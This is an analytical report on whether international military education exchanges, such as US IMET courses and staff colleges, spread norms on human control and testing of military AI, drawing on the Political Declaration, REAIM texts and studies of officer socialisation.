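# Whether Military Education Exchanges Spread Norms on Human Control and Testing of AI

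## How military education exchanges work and how norms might travel through them

In a military education exchange, a host state teaches members of the armed forces of another state, called the sending state. These exchanges center on professional military education (PME), the schooling officers receive throughout their careers, chiefly at academies, staff colleges and war colleges. Foreign military training, which is any instruction one state gives another's forces, is much larger in volume and includes courses of only a few days. Host governments want to pass on skills and build alliances. Many also hope that visitors will take home standards of conduct, such as respect for civilian control and the laws of war. It is less clear whether exchanges can spread two newer standards on military AI: that people keep control over its use, and that armed forces test AI systems before and during service.

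A major might spend a year at a foreign staff college and be taught in a seminar that an army must test an AI system in the conditions where it will operate, and that an officer who understands the system's limits must be able to overrule it. Writing a good essay on the subject and graduating don't show that the seminar will influence the major's own army. For that to happen, the major has to believe what the instructor taught, still believe it when a commander wants the system working by next week, and eventually reach a post with some say over orders, doctrine or procurement.

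### Forms of exchange, and who pays for them

Academy places are the longest type of exchange. Foreign cadets at the US service academies in West Point, Annapolis and Colorado Springs live and study alongside American cadets for a full degree. Staff colleges take mid-career officers, often majors, usually for about a year, and prepare them to plan operations and run a headquarters. War colleges teach strategy to more senior officers. Short courses mostly teach a particular skill, such as flying an aircraft or disposing of explosives. A host can also send a mobile training team abroad. The team may reach many more soldiers, but those soldiers never live among their hosts.

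Multinational colleges and centres mix officers and officials from many countries. The US runs six regional centres for security studies, including the George C. Marshall Center in Germany. Their participants are generally lieutenant colonels or above, and include diplomats, police and parliamentarians, according to *Justification for Security Cooperation Program and Activity Funding* (2026), a budget document from the Department of War (called the Department of Defense until 2025). Britain, France, China, Russia and India also teach foreign officers. The US figures are the most useful because US law requires the State Department to publish the unclassified parts of an annual training report online.

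The sending state can buy a place on a US course through Foreign Military Sales, the channel it also uses to buy American equipment. Alternatively, the State Department can pay from its security assistance funds, or the Pentagon can pay from its own budget. The best-known grant programme is International Military Education and Training (IMET), which the State Department funds and manages jointly with the Pentagon's Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA).

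DSCA's *International Training*, a chapter of the agency's management manual, sets out rules for IMET that favour training in the United States. Courses take place mainly at American military schools so that students meet American officers and see their practices and standards. If IMET pays for any of a student's transoceanic travel, the training must normally last at least five weeks. Technical training should be a small part of a country's programme, and sniper training is not allowed. A branch called Expanded IMET, which also admits civilians, covers defence management, civilian control, military justice and human rights.

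Both governments help choose the students. The sending state finds and screens candidates, and an American office in the country helps it plan the courses it needs. Officials from the regional US command, DSCA and the State Department then settle each country's programme line by line at an annual meeting. Under the DSCA manual, IMET students are career personnel "likely to occupy key positions" in their country's defence establishment. Only DSCA can grant an exception for staff colleges and above.

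US officials also vet the students. When the United States pays for the training, the vetting includes a check under the Leahy laws, which bar assistance to foreign units when there is credible information that they have committed gross violations of human rights. GAO's *International Military Students* (2024), a study by Congress's audit office, notes that the Leahy check is not required for students whose own governments pay.

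### How many people, and how much money

The largest count comes from the dataset in *Tracking the rise of United States foreign military training* (McLauchlin, Seymour and Boulanger Martel, 2022), which records 2,395,272 people whom the United States trained in 34 programmes from 1999 to 2016, or about 133,000 a year. The total covers training of very different kinds and lengths, and only a fraction of those people had anything like the major's year abroad.

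GAO's figures give a better idea of who comes to the United States itself. GAO counted 37,802 students from 177 countries on courses at US military sites between October 2019 and March 2023, a period that includes the pandemic. The total includes repeat visitors each time they came.

| Programme | Students | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign Military Sales | 25,586 | Sending state, in some cases with US grants |
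| IMET | 7,319 | State Department |
| Regional centres | 2,434 | Pentagon |
| Regional Defense Fellowship Program | 1,028 | Pentagon |
| Narcotics control and law enforcement | 753 | State Department |
| Other programmes | 682 | Various |

About two thirds of the students came through the sales channel, and 19 percent came through IMET. About 40 percent of students stayed for 90 days or longer, while 21 percent stayed for two weeks or less. Not all of the long stays were staff college years, since pilot training also takes months. Eight countries, led by Colombia and Saudi Arabia, sent nearly a third of the students.

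More recent totals are harder to interpret. The Defense Security Cooperation University (DSCU), which manages much of this work for the Pentagon, reports more than 70,000 international military students a year in an undated leaflet with data for fiscal 2025, but it does not define the figure. GAO's count works out to roughly 10,800 a year, so DSCU's figure presumably includes people taught outside the United States.

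The detailed public record stops earlier. *Which foreign security and defence forces have been trained*, a database by Security Force Monitor, a project at Columbia Law School, draws on the official annual reports and ends with fiscal 2020–2021. The project wrote in *Detailed sourcing for our database of 255,007 U.S. foreign military trainings* (December 2024) that the next two reports had not appeared online and that neither department had explained why.

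DSCA's *Updates to Chapter 10 Foreign Military Training Report Requirements and Responsibilities* (2026), an August memorandum, has since clarified that officials must record the partner country, the number of students and their units, the dates and place of training, and the American units involved. Military exercises do not count as training. The list does not include what students learned or what they did after they went home, so even a complete report would not answer the question about the major.

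IMET is cheap by the standards of military aid. Congress gave it $119.15 million in each of fiscal 2025 and 2026, which in 2026 was about 1.3 percent of funding for the group of security assistance accounts that includes it. The Trump administration has proposed cutting it by a fifth, to $95 million, for fiscal 2027. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs* (2026), the House passed a bill in July 2026 that would keep funding at $119.15 million, and a stopgap law holds most spending near 2026 levels until 11 December 2026.

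The Department of War's own request for 2027 would keep funding for academy places almost level, at $4.9 million, and cut funding for the regional centres from $87.6 million to $82.5 million. It would more than double funding for the Regional Defense Fellowship Program, which teaches counterterrorism and irregular warfare, from $14.5 million to $30.4 million. If Congress accepted both requests, American money would shift from general military education towards those subjects.

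### What US law requires hosts to teach

Congress requires one group of programmes to teach norms. These programmes operate under Section 333 of Title 10, which allows the Pentagon to train and equip foreign forces for tasks such as counterterrorism, border security and military intelligence. Congress enacted the section in December 2016 and widened its human rights provisions a year later. The U.S. Code's *Foreign security forces* (2017) requires each programme to include elements that promote respect for the law of armed conflict, human rights, the rule of law and civilian control of the military.

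To meet the requirement, the Secretary of Defense must certify before a programme begins that the Pentagon or the State Department is giving, or will give, the forces concerned a comprehensive curriculum on these subjects. The original version required only a curriculum on human rights and the law of armed conflict. The 2017 amendment added the rule of law and training that strengthens civilian control.

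The Defense Institute of International Legal Studies (DIILS), a Pentagon law school for foreign forces, does much of the teaching. Its *Rule of Law Fast Facts* (2024) states that the aim is to increase partners' understanding of these norms and their commitment to them. However, the institute tracks and reports completion of the requirement. Commitment is harder to measure than attendance, a problem that also affects most of the research on exchanges.

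The duty also covers only programmes under section 333, so it does not apply to a major attending a staff college on an IMET grant. Such students do meet similar material, since a DSCU textbook describes IMET and sales-funded students as "purposely exposed" to human rights policies and issues. The U.S. Code's *Foreign security forces*, in the version current in November 2026, keeps the requirement but does not mention AI, human control of weapons or testing. An instructor may raise these topics in a class on the law of armed conflict, but section 333 does not require this.

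### How a norm might travel

A norm is a shared standard of appropriate behaviour for members of a group. It differs from a written rule in that members expect the behaviour of one another and think less of a colleague who falls short. If every officer in an army treats a regulation on software testing as paperwork, the army has a rule but no norm. Norm diffusion is the spread of a norm from one group or state to another. Socialisation is the process by which a person comes to accept a group's norms through teaching, observation and contact. An officer who orders a test only because an inspector is coming has complied with the rule without accepting the norm.

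There are four main routes by which an exchange might pass on a norm.

**Formal teaching** is the most visible route. The host puts the norm into lectures, case studies and exams, as DIILS does with the law of armed conflict. For AI, an instructor might describe a system that worked on the training range but failed in a city. Such teaching gives officers knowledge and vocabulary, but may or may not convince them that the norm is right.

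Students can learn by **watching their hosts**, even if nobody at the college intends it. During a staff exercise, a visiting major may see an American colonel question a computer's recommendation and ask for the data behind it, or accept it without checking. The major can learn from either. A mobile team that visits for three weeks gives students much less to observe than a year in residence.

**Friendship and later contact** can last for decades after the course. DSCA lists rapport and communication links among the aims of IMET, and the regional centres build alumni networks. An officer who is unsure how to test a new system might call a former classmate who has done it. The same friendship could also help speed up an arms purchase, so contact does not necessarily spread norms about testing or human control.

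**Material incentives** work mainly on the sending government, which may adopt the host's standards to keep its aid, buy equipment or take part in joint operations. The Leahy laws are an example. Incentives can work without persuading any officer, but the behaviour may stop when the reward does. The threat of losing aid may also have little effect on a government that pays for its own places.

### The chain from classroom to practice

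These routes describe how a norm might reach an officer. For the norm to change what an army does, four things have to happen in order. The officer is taught the norm, in class or by example, and accepts it. The officer then keeps to it under pressure at home, where superiors may want speed and colleagues may think the foreign course naive, and finally gains enough authority to change rules or practice.

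A chain like this loses officers at every link. If, for illustration, half of those who reach each link get past it, one officer in sixteen would get through all four. But a low rate of success need not mean a small effect, because a single graduate who becomes head of procurement can impose testing on a whole army.

The links also affect one another. An officer who delays a popular new system by insisting on more tests may annoy the people who decide on promotions. The graduates who keep most firmly to the norm would then be the least likely to gain the authority to spread it, and some officers may be promoted because they abandoned it.

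The effects of these exchanges are hard to measure because differences between trained and untrained people that existed before the training can be mistaken for its results. This problem is called a selection effect. IMET makes such differences almost certain, since its rules call for people who are likely to reach high office. If IMET graduates become generals more often than their peers, selection may explain this as well as the course does. Similarly, a government that already favours civilian control may send officers who favour it too. A convincing study has to compare graduates with similar officers who stayed at home, or question the same officers before and after the course, and preferably again some years later.

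Researchers who have studied older norms disagree about how exchanges affect officers' beliefs and conduct. Some argue that exchanges change what officers believe, and that conduct follows. Others argue that exchanges build contacts between officers more than they change convictions. A third view is that training adds military capability without adding restraint in its use. A fourth is that officers pass on the host's actual conduct, whatever its courses teach.

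## The norms on human control and testing of military AI, and what officers are taught about them

The clearest statements of the two norms are in two international texts, neither legally binding. The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023. The third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in A Coruña, Spain, ended with the REAIM *Pathways to Action* (2026).

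Both texts cover much more than weapons. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) is a line-by-line commentary on the Declaration. Shawn Steene is a Pentagon official who helped develop the Declaration, and Chris Jenks is a legal adviser to the US Army. They explain that "military AI capabilities" include payroll and promotion software as well as tools that help commanders make decisions on the battlefield.

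### What the texts ask of an army

Suppose the major from the staff college goes home to an army that has bought software for finding military vehicles in drone footage. The supplier tested it over open desert, but the army wants to use it over towns, where a delivery lorry can look much like a military one from above.

Three of the Declaration's ten measures apply directly to this case. Under measure G, states should train the people who use an AI system or approve its use to understand what it can and cannot do. The training should enable them to judge when to rely on the system and make them less prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Steene and Jenks read the measure as covering commanders as well as operators, so both the sergeant at the screen and the colonel who authorises the software would need to know about the lorries.

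Under Measure I, states should rigorously test the safety, security and effectiveness of each system within its "well-defined uses" for as long as it is in service. Flying over towns is arguably a new use, so test results from the desert would not be enough. If a system keeps learning or is updated after it enters service, states should also check that its critical safety features still work.

Under Measure J, states should have safeguards for when a system fails anyway, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. The major's army would need a way to notice that the software had started to flag lorries, and a way to switch it off.

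*Pathways to Action* covers many of the same norms, with more attention to how an army would put them into practice. The closest it comes to a rule on human control is paragraph 12, under which AI systems that support decisions should not replace human judgement. Paragraph 13 recommends that operators and their chain of command go through structured training before a system enters operational use, and that relevant personnel be involved in development and testing.

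Under paragraph 15, states should write testing requirements into policy, doctrine and procurement, and limit each system to the uses for which it has been tested and validated. An army that followed this advice would have required a trial over a town in the purchase contract. The document has no equivalent of measure J, which covers switching systems off.

Military academies appear once, in paragraph 23a, which is part of a list of voluntary confidence-building measures, or steps states take to reassure one another. States would share information about their policies, oversight and legal reviews, partly through their academies. The same list includes visits and exchanges related to facilities or centres of excellence, and paragraph 24 recommends regional centres and knowledge-sharing hubs to help developing countries. None of these measures commits a host to teach foreign officers about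 control or testing. An academy could contribute under paragraph 23a by publishing its staff's work on legal reviews, without changing what it teaches.

### How much the wording leaves open

The Declaration refers to accountability within "a responsible human chain of command and control", and *Pathways to Action* refers to human judgement and involvement. Neither text contains the phrase "human control". The difference between the two wordings could matter in practice. A human chain of command might approve a weapon that then selects its own targets for several hours. Such use would be harder to reconcile with a norm that a person should judge each of a machine's recommendations.

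The word "appropriate" causes more trouble, because it qualifies the judgement in measure G, the testing in measure I and the safeguards in measure J. Steene and Jenks take it to mean that the worse the consequences of a failure, the more rigorous the testing should be. Targeting software would therefore need more rigorous testing than payroll software, but the major still would not know how many lorries the targeting software may mistake for military vehicles before the army has to withdraw it.

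Paragraph 12 has the same difficulty. The degree of human involvement should be appropriate given the operational context, the system's function and technical characteristics, the risks and benefits, and human factors such as training and fatigue, but the paragraph sets no minimum. A colonel under rocket fire could cite it to justify spending five seconds on each target, and a legal adviser could cite it to ask for five minutes.

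Flexible wording is useful because a fixed review time that suits an intelligence report could be fatal in missile defence. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes regional meetings where participants pointed out that decision-support software and cyber operations may need quite different human roles. But a norm also depends on colleagues noticing when someone falls short of it, which is difficult if nobody can say what counts as falling short. An instructor who wants to teach these norms therefore has to supply what the texts lack, through worked cases and arguments about where the limits lie.

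Measure J is also less of a rule about human control than it first appears, because a state could follow it without having a person operate the safeguard. As an example of a suitable safeguard, Steene and Jenks give the AI-enabled systems that monitor space rockets and destroy them if something goes wrong. These systems react much faster than a person could.

Governments have been debating how to word human control in UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports growing support in 2025 for the term "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Most states endorsed it, but they disagreed about its legal force. Austria, Pakistan and the Red Cross argued that the law of armed conflict already implicitly requires human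 control and judgment. The United States argued that the law does not itself require them, though they are useful ways to comply with it. India and Israel had doubts about the term, including whether it would apply during design as well as use.

This disagreement could easily affect what officers are taught. An Austrian instructor following the government's position would teach human control as a legal duty, while an American one would teach it as good practice. A student who attended both courses might reasonably conclude that human control is optional.

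States disagree about what "responsible" military AI means. Afina reports that some states opposed any use of AI that makes weapons more lethal, while others thought responsible governments had to develop military AI, within the law, because of how wars are now fought. Participants also noted that lawyers, engineers and policymakers mean different things by "the human element", and some asked whether pressing a button would count.

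### Which governments support the texts

Support for the REAIM documents has fallen since 2024. The first summit's Call to Action had 57 endorsements, according to the European Leadership Network's *What does global military AI governance need*, and the second summit's Blueprint for Action had 61, according to a Carnegie Council article (2024).

The number of endorsements for *Pathways to Action* depends on the date of the count. *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2026) gave 35 just after the summit. Three weeks after the summit ended, *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, gave 40, out of 85 states that had attended. By July, the list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, had reached 45 names.

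The Political Declaration had 32 endorsing states on 1 November 2023, according to Steene and Jenks. It had grown to 54 by the following March, according to *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), a notice from the law firm Akin Gump.

| Text | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action (The Hague, 2023) | 57 | Yes | Yes |
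| Political Declaration (2023) | 54 by March 2024 | Yes | No |
| Blueprint for Action (Seoul, 2024) | 61 | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action (A Coruña, 2026) | 45 by July 2026 | No | No |

Many military education exchanges involve at least one government that has not endorsed the most recent statement of the norms. Among the states that teach foreign officers, Britain and France are on the Spanish list of endorsers, but the United States, China, India and Russia are not. The organisers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. Colombia and Saudi Arabia, which had the most students on American courses in GAO's count, are also absent.

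An endorsement is only a rough sign of what a government believes. Afina lists many reasons why states held back from endorsing the earlier REAIM documents. Some governments saw the 2024 text only at the summit. Others needed clearance from several ministries, were waiting to finish a national AI strategy, preferred to negotiate at the United Nations, or thought the summits too Western.

A country that refuses to sign a document on military AI may still endorse a similar norm elsewhere, as China did. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* (2026) reports that China rejected the 2024 Blueprint mainly because of its language on human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Two months later, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control of such decisions. China evidently objected to something about the Blueprint's text or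 the forum.

Signatures can also overstate support, because a foreign ministry can endorse a document without the new training, test ranges and contracts that following it may require. States that endorsed the Political Declaration agreed to release appropriate information about how they were carrying it out, but each state could decide what was appropriate.

### The American withdrawal

The Declaration briefly had its own form of international education. In March 2024 the State Department hosted a two-day meeting of 161 participants from 60 countries. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) describes an agenda that drew heavily on the Pentagon's approach to AI, including its ethics principles and an online toolkit for officials. The countries then set up three working groups, including one on assurance, which means showing that a system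 is safe and effective for its intended use.

That work stopped when the US administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security, whose later article *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes the American effort as suspended. Any state can still follow the text, but the group that was meant to turn "appropriate and rigorous testing" into usable guidance has lost its organiser. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that the REAIM summits could take over some of the Declaration's work helping less experienced armed forces. Kenya plans to host the next summit in April 2027.

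The United States has also opposed work on the subject at the United Nations. In October 2025 it voted against a resolution on military AI, after supporting an earlier one, and it stayed away from the discussions that followed in Geneva in June 2026. It could still test its own weapons thoroughly while rejecting UN oversight. In a United States statement (2025) to the UN, American officials maintained that their country still sets the "global gold standard" for responsible military use and called efforts at global control counterproductive.

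More recent events are harder to explain as a dispute over who makes the rules. According to a *Washington Post* investigation, American and Russian diplomats pushed through deletions from the draft text in the UN talks on autonomous weapons in September 2026. The deleted passages would have required weapons to operate predictably and reliably, and people to review military targets that AI had identified before a strike. Tan Jingjing (2026), in a Chinese-language report for the state news agency Xinhua, and *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet NV, both summarise the *Post*'s reporting. The *Post* cited documents it had seen and three people familiar with the talks. If its account is right, the deletions affected the substance of both norms.

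US domestic policy is also changing. Just Security notes that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and sets "any lawful use" as the only constraint on AI. In June, President Trump ordered that the 2023 directive on autonomous weapons be updated within 90 days. The directive requires senior officials to review most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Steene and Jenks cite it to illustrate the Declaration's measure on senior oversight. According to Tan, the government had not published a new version by late September.

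An instructor at an American war college could still teach every measure in the Declaration, but foreign students may notice that the U.S. government no longer promotes it.

### What governments and experts want military schools to do

GC REAIM, a commission that the Dutch government launched in 2023, has tried to add some detail. Its report *Responsible by Design* (2025) argues that armed forces should build legal and ethical compliance into AI systems from the start of development, and into their own institutions. According to RSIS's summary, the report's three guiding principles are that international law applies, that design and testing should be systematic throughout a system's life, and that the people involved need support to make their own informed choices.

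Of the commission's core recommendations, the closest to education is a central network of experts who would spread knowledge and help countries develop their abilities. RSIS notes that *Pathways to Action* omitted this network and suggests that states were wary of paying for another international body. The regional centres and knowledge hubs in paragraph 24 could serve some of the same purposes, but each would need a government willing to fund it. UNIDIR opened a centre in Geneva in June 2026 for research, dialogue and help with national capacity.

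UNIDIR's consultations show in more detail what governments want. Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands convened five regional meetings between May and December 2025, and Afina, who attended all of them, summarised the discussions. Participants wanted commanders, other decision-makers and users to receive adequate training on a system's functions, its limitations and the ways it can fail. This is close to measure G. Several participants saw defence universities as places to develop responsible leaders and align practice within a region.

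They also recommended a "train-the-trainers" approach, in which a programme teaches instructors who then teach others. This would suit the two norms. A course for twenty visiting majors teaches only those twenty, most of whom will never buy or approve an AI system. If they were instructors at their own staff colleges, they could teach the material to hundreds of officers a year, in their own language and with examples from their own army.

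Many participants felt that the defence sector had been left out of the discussions. This is one of the better arguments for using military exchanges, since diplomats have negotiated most of the wording of the norms and officers will have to apply them. Some states wanted more direct dialogue between armed forces, and a few thought certain subjects were too sensitive to discuss with anyone else. Others preferred to keep civilian experts and companies involved.

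Most of the states consulted expect to buy military AI from abroad, which affects what their officers need to learn about testing. A major from one of these states is unlikely to design a test programme, and would benefit more from knowing which questions to put to a supplier, how to read the answers, and when to insist on a local trial. Participants in the consultations wanted governments to carry out or at least approve the testing of systems they buy from private or foreign suppliers, but noted that many developing countries lack the resources for some of the measures under discussion. A course built around the Pentagon's laboratories and ranges might give these officers little they could use.

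An exercise at the meetings gives some idea of participants' priorities. They imagined buying AI systems and divided votes among ten ways of gaining assurance about them. The table shows the percentage of each region's votes that went to six of these ways for a swarm of surveillance drones.

| Assurance measure | Africa | Asia-Pacific | Europe and North America | Latin America and Caribbean | West Asia and Middle East |
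|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent reliability | 22.7 | 23.9 | 18.8 | 12.5 | 22.7 |
| Repeated performance reviews | 16.7 | 18.5 | 15.6 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Access to all information from before deployment | 15.2 | 17.4 | 9.4 | 12.5 | 18.2 |
| Repeated legal reviews | 9.8 | 6.5 | 15.6 | 25.0 | 10.6 |
| Complete control of maintenance | 15.2 | 8.7 | 3.1 | 16.7 | 12.1 |
| Independent review by a third party | 4.5 | 0 | 3.1 | 0 | 0 |

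In every region, at least 15 percent of votes went to repeated performance reviews, which fits the norm that testing should continue after purchase. Hardly anyone chose an independent review. Its share was higher when the imagined purchase was decision-support software, at 16.1 percent in Europe and North America and 11.1 percent in Latin America and the Caribbean, but it was still below 5 percent in the other three regions.

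These figures are only a rough guide. Afina reports percentages, not vote counts, and the Latin American percentages for the drone swarm would fit a total of just 24 votes, so one vote could move a result by about four points. The figures still suggest that officers from different regions could agree that an army should test its systems but disagree about who should do the checking.

### What officers learn about AI

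"AI in military education" can refer to three different activities. The first is using AI to teach, as when a lecturer drafts exam questions with a chatbot. The second is learning to use AI, as when an officer practises searching intelligence reports with an AI tool. The third involves norms: officers learn where such a tool fails, what evidence they should demand before relying on it, and who has to answer for the decision. A practical course can cover these limits and duties too, but an officer can become quick with a tool without learning any of them.

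The distinction is useful for examining NATO's Defence Education Enhancement Programme (DEEP), which helps partner countries improve their military schools. In March 2026 the programme gathered experts in Olsztyn, Poland, to work on a guide for instructors. NATO's *"AI PME Instructor Employment Guide" Update* (2026) describes four days of discussion about the role of an AI instructor, the skills it requires, and training scenarios that use AI and virtual reality. The group also examined DEEPAIx, a platform that supports teachers.

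Most of this concerns using AI to teach. The group returned to Olsztyn in April 2026 for a second meeting to refine the instructor's role and the list of skills, and NATO's update on the meeting describes the guide as unfinished. Neither update mentions human control of military AI or the testing of military systems.

The guide could still cover both human control and testing. If its list of skills required instructors to explain automation bias, or one of its scenarios involved a system that nobody had tested in local conditions, the norms would reach every school that adopted the guide. Because DEEP works with teachers, it is already close to the train-the-trainers model that governments recommended to UNIDIR. So far, though, NATO describes the project as mainly about using AI to improve teaching.

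One programme does not show what all the others teach. The American war colleges and regional centres, the Baltic Defence College in Estonia, UN bodies and the Red Cross also teach officers from many countries. US law does not guarantee that American courses teach the norms, since even the human rights curriculum it requires need not cover AI. A course title such as "AI for military leaders" could describe any of the three activities. Better evidence of whether a course teaches the norms would be its reading list, its exercises, and whether a student can fail for trusting a machine too readily.

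No published study appears to have measured whether military exchanges pass on norms about human control or testing of AI. Even a detailed syllabus would show only what the host offered. Arguments for and against expecting exchanges to spread these norms rely on research into older norms, such as civilian control and the laws of war, and on experiments on automation bias that were not about exchanges.

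A direct study would not be especially hard to design. Researchers could present the drone software case to visiting officers before and after the course, and to similar officers who stayed at home, and count how many ask where the supplier tested the software. To learn whether the course changed more than the officers' answers, researchers would also have to look at what the graduates' armies bought and how those armies tested it.

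## The view that exchanges change what officers believe

The political scientist Carol Atkinson has made the fullest case that a year at a foreign military college can change what officers believe, and that some of them go on to change their own countries. She served in the US Air Force for 26 years and studied at its Command and Staff College, where she later taught. She told the USC Center on Public Diplomacy in *Meet the Author* that she made good friends among the foreign officers when she was a student there.

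### Why a year abroad might change an officer

Atkinson begins her argument with how visiting officers spend their days. *The Role of U.S. Elite Military Schools in Promoting Intercultural Understanding* (2015) describes seminar groups of about 14 to 20 students who study together eight hours a day for six months. A group of 14 at the Air Force's staff college typically has two foreign officers, each from a different country, so neither can spend the day with a compatriot.

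Most foreign officers bring their families. Their children go to local schools, and volunteers called sponsors help the families settle in and invite them for Thanksgiving. The Army's staff college in Leavenworth, Kansas, gives each foreign student three sponsors. Foreign students also go on field trips, which have included meetings with members of Congress, town council sessions and a visit to a prison. Atkinson gives this daily experience at least as much weight as the lectures. In Kansas, an officer from an authoritarian state can see how the police treat people who have no connections, instead of only reading about the rule of law.

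On this view, some exchanges should work better than others. In *Does Soft Power Matter?* (2010), Atkinson says an exchange is more likely to spread norms when visitors have deep and extensive contact with their hosts, feel that they share an identity with them, and reach a politically influential position after they go home.

Shared identity comes more easily to military students, because officers from very different countries still recognise one another as members of the same profession. Sandor Fabian, a former Hungarian officer, suggests another reason they might listen to American instructors. In *Improving Foreign Militaries* (2020), he draws on earlier research to argue that armed forces admire and copy those that have recently won wars, sometimes even when the copied methods don't suit them. Officers may also rate foreign teaching highly. In a survey of African military personnel by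 Kwesi Aning and Joseph Siegle, cited in Grewal's *Norm Diffusion through US Military Training in Tunisia* (2022), respondents said by two to one that international training had done more than domestic training to shape their service's identity.

The condition that graduates later reach senior positions is the easiest to document. By 2014 more than 7,500 foreign officers had graduated from the Leavenworth college, and over half of them had become generals. About one in thirty had become head of their armed forces, commander of a multinational force or head of state. The 28 heads of state included Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono, who graduated in 1991 and later became president of Indonesia.

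Atkinson acknowledges that such careers are to be expected, since governments pick officers who are already rising. That hardly matters for this part of the argument, because an officer who has accepted a norm and then becomes chief of the army can bring it to the top whether or not the college helped with the promotion. Officers also have to go home, while many civilian students stay. Atkinson notes in her 2010 article that about 80,000 Chinese went to the United States to study or do research from 1979 to 1989, and that only about a third of them had gone home by the early 1990s.

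Mark Nieman and Max Allamong provide a civilian parallel in their research on the education of leaders from countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, between 1945 and 2015. They report in The Journal of Politics Blog's *Can You Teach Democracy?* that leaders who had attended any university were more likely to carry out democratic reforms than leaders who had not. Only those who had studied in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand were also more likely to strengthen courts and protect human rights. Nieman and Allamong credit broad courses in the social sciences and classes where students can argue with their teachers. The seminars Atkinson describes resemble these classes, though a mid-career major has had longer to form opinions than a twenty-year-old student.

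### Whether countries that send officers become freer

Atkinson first tested her theory on whole countries. *Constructivist Implications of Material Power* (2006) examined contacts between armed forces from 1972 to 2000 and found that countries which sent officers to the United States tended to become more democratic afterwards. In a 2015 article drawing on her later book, she reported that countries that took part in exchanges at the war and staff colleges were more than twice as likely to succeed in moving towards democracy as countries that did not. If such transitions are rare, doubling the chance of one may still leave it low.

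In the 2010 study, Atkinson examined whether governments also treated their citizens better, covering up to 158 countries between 1980 and 2006. She used two established indices. One measures freedom of movement, speech, religion and political participation, along with workers' rights. The other measures protection from torture, unlawful killing, disappearance and political imprisonment. She compared countries that took part in military exchanges with countries that did not, allowing for differences in democracy, wealth, war, trade with the United States and several other factors.

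For an average country, taking part in exchanges raised the likelihood of a good record on the basic freedoms by 7.81 percent and lowered the likelihood of a bad record by 6.69 percent. It had no clear effect on torture and killing. Atkinson offers two possible explanations for the difference. American colleges may discuss free speech more than torture, and a returning officer takes less risk by arguing for freer elections than by accusing a president of murder.

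The American government had not kept good attendance records, which seriously limits these results. Atkinson could only code whether each country took part in a given year, so a country that sent one major to Leavenworth counted the same as a country that sent fifty. If exchanges work by changing officers' minds, fifty graduates should matter more than one, but Atkinson could not test this.

The timing also fits the theory a little poorly. Atkinson measured the link between exchanges and freedoms after delays of one to six years, and found that it was strongest after one year and about two thirds smaller after six. A major needs many years to become a general, so one might expect the link to grow over time. Some of the decline could be because older information usually predicts less well than recent information, but a change that appears within a year is unlikely to come from a new generation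 of leaders.

Tomislav Ruby and Douglas Gibler studied coups instead. For *US Professional Military Education and Democratization Abroad* (2010), they compared countries using a dataset that included both students on American grants and students whose own governments had paid. According to Grewal's summary, they found that coups were less likely in countries with US training. They attribute this to officers absorbing the idea of civilian control and taking it home.

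The same pattern could arise without any change of belief. A president who fears the army may not want to let its most ambitious officers make powerful friends abroad, so the countries that send many officers may be those where a coup was already unlikely. Ruby and Gibler measured training and coups. Fabian points out that they had no direct evidence of what officers believed. Other researchers have found that some US training raises the risk of a coup.

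### What officers say after their training

Surveys of officers give more direct evidence of what they believe. For her book *Military Soft Power* (2014), Atkinson surveyed 244 foreign officers at the end of their exchange in the United States. She concluded that the stay had given them more positive views of the country and a better understanding of its values. When she asked for the most important thing they had learned, officers mentioned how Americans think and live and how their democracy works.

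The survey is useful evidence of what visiting officers notice, but weaker evidence that their beliefs changed, because a survey at the end of a course can't establish what they thought when they arrived. The officers were also about to leave people who had been kind to them for a year, which may have made their answers more favorable. Officers can also understand American values well without wanting their own countries to adopt them.

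Jungdahl and Lambert (2012), whose work Fabian describes, address part of this problem. They surveyed international students in the 2010 class at the US National Defense University before and after the course, and found that their appreciation of democracy and human rights had risen significantly. Because the survey measured change in the same students, liberal views they already held on arrival cannot explain the rise. But the study had no comparison group of similar officers who stayed home, and the second survey could not show whether the change would last. By then the students had also learned which answers their hosts preferred, which may have influenced their responses.

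Fabian's survey in Hungary includes the missing comparison. In the summer of 2019 he questioned 350 officers and non-commissioned officers at four military sites, of whom 140 had taken IMET courses and 210 had not. They rated their agreement with three statements from 1 to 10. The first was that democratic values, such as free elections, must be respected in every circumstance, and the second was that universal human rights must be. The third was that the military should take part in forming domestic policy, so a lower score means more support for civilian control.

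Fabian also matched the US-trained personnel with others similar in characteristics such as rank, age and education. The last column of the table shows the remaining gap, as a range where his two matching methods gave different results.

| Statement | Average without US training | Average with US training | Gap | Gap after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect democratic values | 6.1 | 7.8 | +1.7 | +1.1 to +1.3 |
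| Respect human rights | 6.6 | 7.5 | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| Military should help form domestic policy | 3.5 | 3.1 | −0.4 | −0.6 to −0.7 |

Matching removed roughly a third of the gap on democracy and two fifths of the gap on human rights, so a good part of the original difference probably came from the kind of people who went to the United States. The remaining gap on democracy is substantial, but the one on human rights is small enough that chance could plausibly explain it.

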